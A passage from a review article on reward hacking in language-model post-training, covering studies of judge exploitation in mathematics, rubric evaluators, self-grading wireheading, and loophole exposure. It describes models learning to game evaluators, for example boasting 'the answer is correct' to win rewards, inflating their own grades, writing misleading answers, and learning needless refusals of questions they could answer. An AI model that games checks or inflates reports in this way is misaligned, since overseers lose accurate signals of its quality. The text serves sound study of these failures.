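Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves early on, and β describes how quickly the improvement fades. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 drafts. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, because the slope there is infinite.

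The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With larger reward models, the gold score peaked later and higher, and more training data also helped. A larger generator gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the original model as a smaller generator's. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

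These curves show how a small model's imitation of a larger model's preferences fails. The gold model only approximated human preferences, and nobody asked people whether the answers produced when its score peaked were better than the later ones.

The same rise and fall appears with newer evaluators. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, then trained three generators with GRPO on the small judges' scores. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, most generators eventually got the full 9 from their own judge, while the gold judge's scores rose and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The largest of these judges, with 14 billion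 parameters, had a reliability score of 0.88 for agreement with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect.

When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising. But Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that a generator had learned to write misleading answers that the gold judge also scored highly, so its rising gold score did not mean its answers were getting better.

### School mathematics with eight judges

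Arithmetic has correct answers, so a mathematics experiment does not need a gold judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. After initial training on 2,000 worked solutions, the generators solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

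The 12 generator–judge pairs used eight judges from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama and OLMo-2 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more likely the judge was to output "Yes" than "No". At each step, the generator wrote 8 answers to each of 8 problems. Training ran for 150 to 250 steps with a fixed judge and no KL penalty. Most pairs had four runs, and a few had two.

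Wang measured a judge's initial skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

Wang measured how badly training fooled a judge by setting a pass mark that 80% of correct answers reached at the start, then tracking the share of wrong answers that reached it. With the 7B Qwen2.5 judge and the smaller generator, that share rose from 16% to 47%. It could have risen by at most 84 percentage points, so the 31-point rise was about 37% of the maximum. Wang calls this percentage the fooled fraction, and its average over steps 101 to 150 is the plateau.

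The table orders the pairs by AUC. Accuracy and acceptance are for the held-out problems, at the start and at step 150.

| Judge | Generator | AUC | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.82 |
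| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.61 → 0.47 | not logged | 0.98 |
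| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.97 |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs where Wang logged it, but the largest gain in average held-out accuracy for any pair at any point was 0.037. That figure is probably too high, because it is the best of more than 20 measurements, each with a standard error of about 0.03. There may still be small real gains. In one accepted answer, the generator correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

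These results differ from the 2022 curves, in which the gold score first improved. The judges here had false positives from the start, and training increasingly exploited them without a clear period of improvement beforehand. According to Wang, a 2026 self-play experiment by Chenyu Zhou had a similar outcome.

Someone watching the training run could easily have missed the problem, because accuracy on the training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairs. For the smaller generator, it rose from about 0.22 to between 0.29 and 0.47 in the pairs that improved. But the generator picks tokens partly at random during training, which lowers its accuracy somewhat. In the four improved pairs that Wang checked, most of the rise came from the generator becoming less random. It gave its most likely answer more often, and that answer was correct about as often as before.

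Flat accuracy could also mean that the generators were too small, or the training too short, to learn anything. Wang therefore repeated the training with a reward for correct answers instead of the judge's scores, and tested the results on 500 held-out problems. The larger generator's accuracy rose by 0.054 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges' scores had kept that generator from improving. The smaller one gained 0.022, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under a judge is weak evidence about the judge. Its losses are stronger evidence, because its accuracy fell to 0.11 or lower with the weakest judges but was still 0.32 after 150 steps with correct-answer rewards.

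### Judge skill or the gap between judge and generator

Judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus, meaning they were fooled less. Across the 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The larger judge in each family had the lower plateau, but size did not predict the plateau well across families. With the same small generator, the 7B and 8B judges had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

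AUC also leaves much unexplained. The 3B Qwen2.5 judge and the 8B Llama judge had almost the same AUC on the smaller generator's answers, but their plateaus were 0.82 and 0.67, respectively. In a blind test, Wang also used AUC to rank three judges before their training results were known. The ranking was correct, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six.

A rival account holds that what matters is how much more capable the judge is than the generator. This gap account predicts that a mediocre judge could safely supervise a very weak generator, and that even a good judge would get into trouble as its generator caught up. Wang measured the gap as

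$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{AUC}) - \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{accuracy})$$

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)) and accuracy is the generator's score on the held-out problems before training.

The 3B Qwen2.5 judge with the smaller generator has a gap of 2.40, and the 7B judge with the larger generator has a gap of 1.49. Under the gap account, the first pair should have taken at least as long as the second to reach a fooled fraction of one half, but it took about 26 steps and the second took about 90. Another comparison that Wang had chosen in advance had a similar result: the wider-gap pair reached one half after 19 steps and the other after 37.

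These two comparisons are evidence against the gap account but do not rule it out. With only two generators, the gap is the judge's AUC on another scale minus one of two constants, so the two measures are hard to tell apart across the 12 pairs. The plateau's correlation with the gap was −0.30, weaker than its correlation with AUC, but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Neither measure's correlation with how soon the judges were fooled was clearly different from zero. The pairs also share judges and generators, so these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

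The gap account is also most worrying when the judge is weaker than the generator, a case Wang barely tested. Only the 0.6B Qwen3 judge was smaller than its generator, and it solved almost as many of the problems (58.5% against the generator's 61%). Training fooled it about as early and as badly as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge. A proper test would use several generators far more capable than their judges.

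The experiment covers one task and small models that answered with a single word, so the plateaus probably won't appear in the same way with the large evaluators of late 2026. The comparison with correct-answer rewards is easy to repeat for any task with some problems whose answers can be checked.

### Rubric rewards in medicine and science

The medical answers that became longer and less accurate under a rubric were part of a larger set of experiments that Mahmoud and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They distinguish two reasons why rubric scores and quality can diverge: the evaluator can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it can apply the rubric correctly while the rubric omits something important.

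To study misapplied rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical or 19,800 science prompts. The evaluator was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training evaluator had newly credited and calculated the importance-weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

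| Training evaluator | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% rising to 65% | 63% rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all the medical criteria. By the end of training, such errors made up most of what the generator was newly getting credit for. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise in medicine.

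Part of this rise may not come from exploitation, because once a generator stops improving, the criteria that still switch from rejected to credited are mostly borderline cases, where mistakes are common anyway. The rewards are clearer evidence, since GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. Training on the weak evaluator's scores therefore produced a real gain by the rubric's standard, unlike training on the judges' scores in the mathematics experiment, but its scores didn't show when the gain had stopped.

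The pattern is the same on HealthBench, the set of physician-written rubrics. The generator trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The generator trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without a panel. They had the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. As training teaches the generator to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities move closer together. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The method takes little compute, but it measures only how well the generator has learned the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

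That second problem persisted with the better evaluator, GPT-OSS-120B. When overall quality was judged without the rubric on a seven-point scale, medical answers fell by 0.95 points after training with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 2.26 after training with GPT-4o-mini. Science answers fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively. The more accurate evaluator therefore prevented much of the decline, and the rest is consistent with a rubric that mostly rewarded answers for what they included.

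### Models that set their own reward

A generator that grades itself can write down a higher grade without finding any weakness in an evaluator. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests whether models learn to do this. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of a reward instead of earning it, and the name comes from experiments on rats that could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains.

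They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on single-digit arithmetic, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and on summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO. There were three conditions:

- In Control, an external measure set the reward, and the model gave no grade.
- In Honest, the model graded its own answer, but the external measure still set the reward.
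- In Selfgrade, the model's own grade was the reward.

With Llama on summaries, the Selfgrade reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy fell to about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in Control. The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 for summaries but by only about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn to inflate its grades while still doing the task.

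The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is the most useful part of the design, since the model grades itself in both and only the source of the reward differs. In Honest, grades for summaries still exceeded accuracy by 0.55. Africa and Ting interpret this as overconfidence, but "accuracy" here is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Even good summaries seldom score close to 1, so an honest grader could show a large gap. This problem does not affect the fall from 0.20 to 0.05, since both figures are ROUGE scores.

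The set-up is also unusually easy to exploit because the grade is part of the text that the algorithm reinforces, so training directly makes the model more likely to write a high number. Using a frozen copy of the model as the evaluator would prevent this, though the generator could still learn what the copy overrates. Systems in which one model learns both to write and to judge, such as DeepSeek's, fall between these two cases, and how easily they can be exploited depends largely on what else constrains the grades.

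### How a taste for goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a flaw in one reward affected models that people were already using. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4.

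OpenAI traced many of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Its instructions asked for playful language, so some whimsy was intentional.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI doesn't report how large the difference was, but with an algorithm such as GRPO, a small difference would be enough to reinforce the mentions if it was consistent.

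The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of creatures became more common with that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs as training examples, which developers often do, made this worse. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in such data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

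OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention them.

This explanation is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and the company did not retrain a model without the reward to confirm the cause. The evidence for transfer is still fairly good, because mentions of goblins rose together during training in responses with and without the prompt. It is less clear whether this counts as reward hacking, since OpenAI gives no human ratings of responses with and without goblins and concedes that some people found them delightful. The case does show that a faulty reward can still affect the next model after the developer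 has switched it off.

### Correctness and human preference

The mathematics experiment and the self-grading results for arithmetic and film reviews concern only correctness. ROUGE does not measure correctness or preference, even roughly. The 2022 curves, their successor with gpt-oss-120b and the rubric study all compare one model's scores with another's. The panel in the rubric study had matched medical and science experts' pass or fail decisions reasonably well, but on answers by GPT-4 models that had not been trained against a rubric evaluator.

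An experiment with human raters shows why correctness can't be used to measure preference. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) recounts that training a generator with a reward model based on human preferences raised its scores from human evaluators by 9.4 points, while its true performance fell by 1.8. People therefore won't necessarily dislike a model's answers just because its accuracy hasn't improved. A fluent solution with one wrong sum at the end could persuade a hurried reader as easily as it persuaded Wang's judges.

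Training on a model's judgments can also produce answers that people prefer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had people compare answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. A majority of raters preferred the trained model in 50.7% of comparisons and the original in 8.7%, and the rest were ties. Four language-model judges preferred the trained model in between 56.7% and 62.0% of comparisons. The people chose a winner less often than the models did, but both groups favoured the trained model. The raters were not experts and the test was small, so it could easily have missed factual errors like those that appeared in the medical answers.

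The mathematics results are a reason to expect that a model trained on an evaluator's scores for essays will learn to produce whatever the evaluator overrates. They don't show how readers will react, because that depends on how far readers share the evaluator's mistakes.

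## Which of an evaluator's errors the trained model learns

An evaluator can have dozens of flaws, but a generator trained on its scores may exploit only one or two. The first tends to be a mistake that the generator already makes fairly often and the evaluator often accepts. If the evaluator wrongly rewards one answer to one question, the generator mostly memorises that answer, but if it rewards a style or marks down a whole category of questions, the generator also responds differently to new prompts.

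### How often a flaw earns a reward

Some language models that grade mathematics accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace, as equivalent to the correct number. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested for such flaws. One grader accepted many of the absurd answers, but no generator exploited it in training. After fine-tuning made that grader more accurate, a generator did exploit it, for reasons that remain unclear.

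Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain such cases by a pattern's exposure, the number of times per training step that the judge can be expected to reward it at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here N is the number of responses in each step, p is the share of the starting generator's responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern.

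In one run, with 256 responses per step, the generator sometimes replaced its answer with one of two unsupported claims that it was correct. The first was "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The second was "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems", but no theorems followed.

| Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Rewards per step |
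|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced algorithms" | 2.13% | 61% | 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 |
| "Following theorems" | 0.59% | 90% | 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 |

The judge accepted the second boast far more often than the first, but the generator produced the second so rarely that it received less than half as many rewards. The generator was exploiting the first boast by step 60 and never started exploiting the second.

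The generator can also exploit a less common pattern first. In two other runs, it produced a fake system notice somewhat more often than the "following theorems" boast, but the judge accepted the boast three times as often, and the generator exploited the boast first.

### Fourteen loopholes at three doses

The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and 14 kinds of worthless response. Unlike the judges in Wang's mathematics experiment, these judges could see the correct answer. To measure false-positive rates, Lyu and colleagues gave each judge every kind of worthless response on 471 problems.

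The researchers controlled how often the generator produced each pattern by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. The researchers made three versions of the generator and rotated these shares so that every pattern had each share once. A pattern's share was therefore unrelated to how readily a judge accepted the pattern.

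Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs of 300 steps with seven judges, including three runs with no seeded patterns. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs that contained it and were wrong but judged correct rose by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row. This happened in 12 runs. The pattern that came first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the generator's most frequent pattern in only 2. In five runs it led on neither false-positive rate nor frequency, only on their product.

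Those 12 runs are not fully independent, because each started from one of the same three generators. Six later runs provide better evidence. Each had its own generator and only two seeded patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that ranking the patterns by exposure gave a different order from ranking them by one of exposure's two factors. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were correct.

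The false-positive rate is still useful. Across the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 94% of the time. A developer who knows only a judge's false-positive rates can predict fairly well which patterns the trained model will exploit, but not which it will exploit first.

Exposure also roughly predicted when the first exploit would appear. In the main runs, the number of steps before it appeared was about 280 divided by the exposure, so doubling the exposure halved the wait. In the six later runs, it appeared in about two-thirds of the predicted time. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, though some might have in a longer run.

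The results also fit the puzzle from 2025. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%, while the original model, before fine-tuning, accepted them on 13% and 37%. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but generators exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. A much newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted the lone brace on 85% of problems.

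### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues divided their problems into hard ones, which the untrained generator solved in one or two of eight attempts, and easy ones, which it solved in five to seven. The generator exploited a flaw on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and never on the easy problems.

The judges were no more gullible on hard problems. The difference comes from the way GRPO compares each response with others to the same prompt. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, an accepted response has an advantage of

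$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

where the 7 and 8 come from using the sample standard deviation. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of those to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

On easy problems, a worthless response is also compared with many good ones. A boast that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than the average response to a hard problem but slightly worse than the average response to an easy one, so training would discourage it on easy problems. This explanation fits the results well, but the two sets of problems also came from two sources in different proportions, which may account for some of the difference.

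### Why the unseeded runs showed nothing

Before seeding, only 19 of the generator's 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns. A judge that accepted every match would have rewarded about one every 36 steps, or eight in a whole run. In the seeded runs, the judge rewarded a pattern between 234 and 804 times before it counted as exploited. The three unseeded runs showed no exploitation, as one would expect.

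That does not make ordinary training safe. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that a generator began producing two of the same patterns, empty symbols and gibberish, during training without seeding. In Wang's experiment, where the judges accepted ordinary wrong solutions, even the best judge would have accepted roughly seven of the smaller generator's mistakes at every step from the beginning. The comparison is loose because Wang's rewards were graded rather than yes or no, but it shows why only one of the experiments needed seeding.

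A developer could estimate before training how exposed a model is to the evaluator's errors. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each starting generator for each set of problems, about 5% of the number in a training run. That was enough to find every pattern that could win, but they already had a list of patterns to look for.

### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the starting generator, so it doesn't predict later exploits. In four of the six later runs, the generator first exploited the more common of its two patterns, although the judge accepted the rarer one more often. In three of those four, the rarer pattern later replaced it. Once most outputs in a group contain a boast that the judge accepts 61% of the time, any pattern it accepts 90% of the time is above average. The rarer pattern can then spread if the generator still produces it occasionally.

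Blocking a single flaw therefore delays exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the generator had exploited, it exploited a different one only 10 steps later than it had the first in one run, and 20 steps later in the other. In two other runs they instead blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the generator still exploited the same pattern as before.

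### Flaws that go along with good work

The harm an exploit does depends on what else the generator changes to produce it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with the word and still did mostly correct calculations. Their accuracy rose, then levelled off below that of models trained with a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation code with a made-up result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

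With one of the models, Egashira and colleagues repeated this for many three-word phrases. Common phrases that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones gradually disappeared because the generator produced fewer of them as it improved. Rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers could spread along with those answers, and accuracy levelled off. Moderate random errors only slowed training down. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, similarly distinguishes errors that a generator can trigger from errors that it cannot.

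Some evidence suggests the same thing happens in longer answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model on instruction following and medical questions. They added a fixed bonus to the evaluator's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: specific words, a blessing, praise of itself, or a particular layout. The bonus was the same for every feature, so differences between the runs had to come largely from the generator.

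The model learned to exploit six of the eight combinations of feature and task. It had taken up the favoured words by about step 100, but self-praise took more than 450 steps. Features that already accompanied good answers early in training spread fastest. The other two combinations, which the model never exploited, were blessings in instruction-following and the favoured layout in medical answers. The researchers think the model produced these features too rarely to learn to exploit them, as the exposure account would predict, but they did not test this.

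### Rewarded mistakes that stay with one question

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a generator learns from its evaluator and applies to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" half a point, so answering had the higher expected score only when the evaluator was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions, and the test used about 750 others.

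The models learned wrong answers that an evaluator had rewarded, but almost entirely for the training questions. An evaluator accepted its own generator's wrong answers more often than other evaluators did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones.

An artificial evaluator accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary formula that no model could guess. After the generator was trained, the evaluator accepted about 84% of its wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

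The trained models learned little from the evaluator's correct judgments either. Models trained with the answer key were no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. Training with an evaluator that had the correct answers corrected only about one more answer in a hundred than training on the model's own majority answers.

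### Twelve verdicts about former states

Models trained with lenient evaluators learned to answer nearly everything, so Yue and Vance made the evaluators stricter. In the strictest setting, an evaluator based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted Llama's answers only if it rated them at least 98% likely to be correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely to be correct.

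Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve correctly, and the evaluator rejected eleven of those. Before training, Llama could also name the capitals of 187 former states outside the training set. After training, it responded "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but still named a capital for nearly all present-day countries.

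To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the twelve verdicts by hand and left the rest of the grading unchanged. With a fairly lenient evaluator, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused to give 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known when they accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when they rejected all twelve. With a stricter evaluator, rejecting four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

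Llama could still name the capitals after training. When the researchers prevented the models from saying "I don't know", those trained in the strictest setting with the Qwen-based evaluator gave the right capital 94% of the time.

The generator also exaggerated a difference in the evaluator's error rates until it was close to a rule. One strict evaluator, based on OLMo-2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained on its scores refused 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day ones.

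Using a panel of five evaluators did not help. Yue and Vance took the panel's majority vote and set it to accept the same share of answers as a single strict evaluator. The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve, because its members tended to reject the same answers. After training with this panel, Qwen refused to give 85% of the former-state capitals it had previously answered correctly, and Llama refused 95%. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train with one.

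The pattern extended beyond the capitals. On 2,569 new questions, Llama models trained with strict evaluators refused 83% of the "In what country is…?" questions that the untrained model had reliably answered correctly. Models trained with equally strict but random rejections refused 42% of them, and models trained with the answer key refused 3%.

### Why the averages looked normal

The ordinary test set of 750 questions contained only 11 former-state capitals that Llama had been able to answer correctly. Refusing a question it would have got right lowers the score by half a point, so losing all 11 lowers it by 5.5 points out of 750, or about 0.7 on a scale of 100. The abstention rate did not reveal the loss either, since with the lenient evaluator Llama abstained on 6% of the test questions when it had lost the category and on 8% when it had kept it.

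Runs that lost the category had a lower average reward than runs that kept it, at 71.4 against 74.1. But individual runs that kept it scored from 72.0 to 75.4, so a developer with only one finished model would have had no reason to suspect the loss.

Compared with equally strict random rejections, strict evaluators mostly changed which questions the models refused and hardly changed how many. Models trained with strict evaluators refused to give 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and models trained with random rejections refused to give 26.6. The evaluator-trained models refused more often in the categories that the evaluators doubted and less often elsewhere.

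Yue and Vance recommend breaking refusals down by category of question after training. Before training, a developer can also count how many of the model's most consistent answers the evaluator rejects in each category. This count ranked Llama's losses fairly well when the evaluators were strict, but was of little use at the more lenient setting.

They also trained models without an outside evaluator, rewarding each model for giving the answer that most of its own 32 earlier samples had agreed on, or for abstaining if fewer than 20 agreed. On average, this earned almost the same reward as training with the answer key, and the models refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. The method needs short answers that can match, so it doesn't work for essays.

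### Items, categories and forms

Yue and Vance put the errors on one scale by dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions. A value of 0 means the effect did not carry over, and 1 means it was just as large on new questions.

| Error built into or found in the evaluator | Carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejects correct answers on a random half of each type of question | 0.04 |
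| Accepts wrong answers that other evaluators reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects correct answers because it is strict | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

The generator can detect that a question is about a former state, or that its own answer is long, so it can apply what it has learned about either feature wherever that feature occurs. It can't do this with one particular wrong answer that the evaluator would have accepted, because the evaluator is absent when the generator meets a new question and nothing in the question indicates the error.

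For this reason, style spread to new questions. An evaluator that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. The spread was sometimes useful. With one evaluator, Llama began to answer in full sentences, and about a third of the answers it had previously got wrong became right. At the other extreme, a smaller model trained without a KL penalty gave the same invented sentence in reply to 590 of 718 new questions, because its evaluator had accepted it.

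The worthless responses in Lyu and colleagues' experiment were also forms, such as a single brace, that a generator can learn to write and then use as an exploit on every prompt.

### From short answers to essays

The lesson about form probably applies to essays, because similar things happen in stories. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short stories, using a reward model trained on human preferences (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a second experiment, on counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In both experiments, the reward kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell.

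Someone who reads only one of those stories might not object to "galactic". The fault is noticeable only across many stories, so even human raters could miss it if each rates a single text. An admissions officer who reads hundreds of essays would notice such a fault sooner.

If a generator can recognise a pattern, another model can also describe and penalise it. Baldo and colleagues used a second model to look for suspicious patterns every five steps and add a penalty for those it found. This raised the final creative-writing score from 54.8 to 60.5. The most common patterns became rarer but did not disappear, and the list of active penalties tended to grow.

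Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which an evaluator wrongly credited a long medical or scientific answer with meeting a rubric criterion. In 36% the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the evaluator credited something the answer had not said, and in 29% the answer was on topic but did not make the required point. These shares barely changed during training and were nearly the same for the weak and strong evaluators, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors. Training seems to have made the evaluators' existing types of error more frequent.

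The sentences about leadership that GPT-3.5 added to the choral speaking essay are a similar case, since they used the language of reflection but contained little of it. Such sentences fit almost any personal essay, and language models write them readily. If the exposure account is right, they should be among the first things a generator learns to overuse, though nobody seems to have measured this. An essay evaluator gives marks instead of accepting or rejecting essays, so a measure of exposure would also have to include how many extra marks each flaw earns.

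An evaluator's error about a single text matters less in training than in a revision loop or best-of-n, where the developer keeps only that text. GPT-4 gave ten out of ten to the story of Lisa, an invented friend, and that error spoiled the essay. If the same score were used as a training reward, the generator might well learn to invent friends, though it would learn little about Lisa in particular.

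It is less clear whether evaluators of essays also create blind spots about whole categories. One possible example is the AI reviewers that kept giving low scores to papers about a method's limitations. A generator trained on their scores might learn to avoid the subject. Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect in open-ended answers to harmless requests, but the evaluators' rejections did not concentrate in any category, so they had no such pattern to train on.

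## Stronger evaluators, panels of evaluators, and evaluators that answer first

A stronger evaluator or a panel of evaluators usually delays reward hacking or makes it milder, but a generator can still exploit the mistakes that evaluators share. An evaluator that commits to its own answer before judging can avoid nearly all false positives on questions with a definite answer, but essays have no such answer. For writing, the best-supported change is to train the evaluator on professional writers' edits. This approach has passed a test with human readers, though only under light optimisation.

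### Reward-model ensembles

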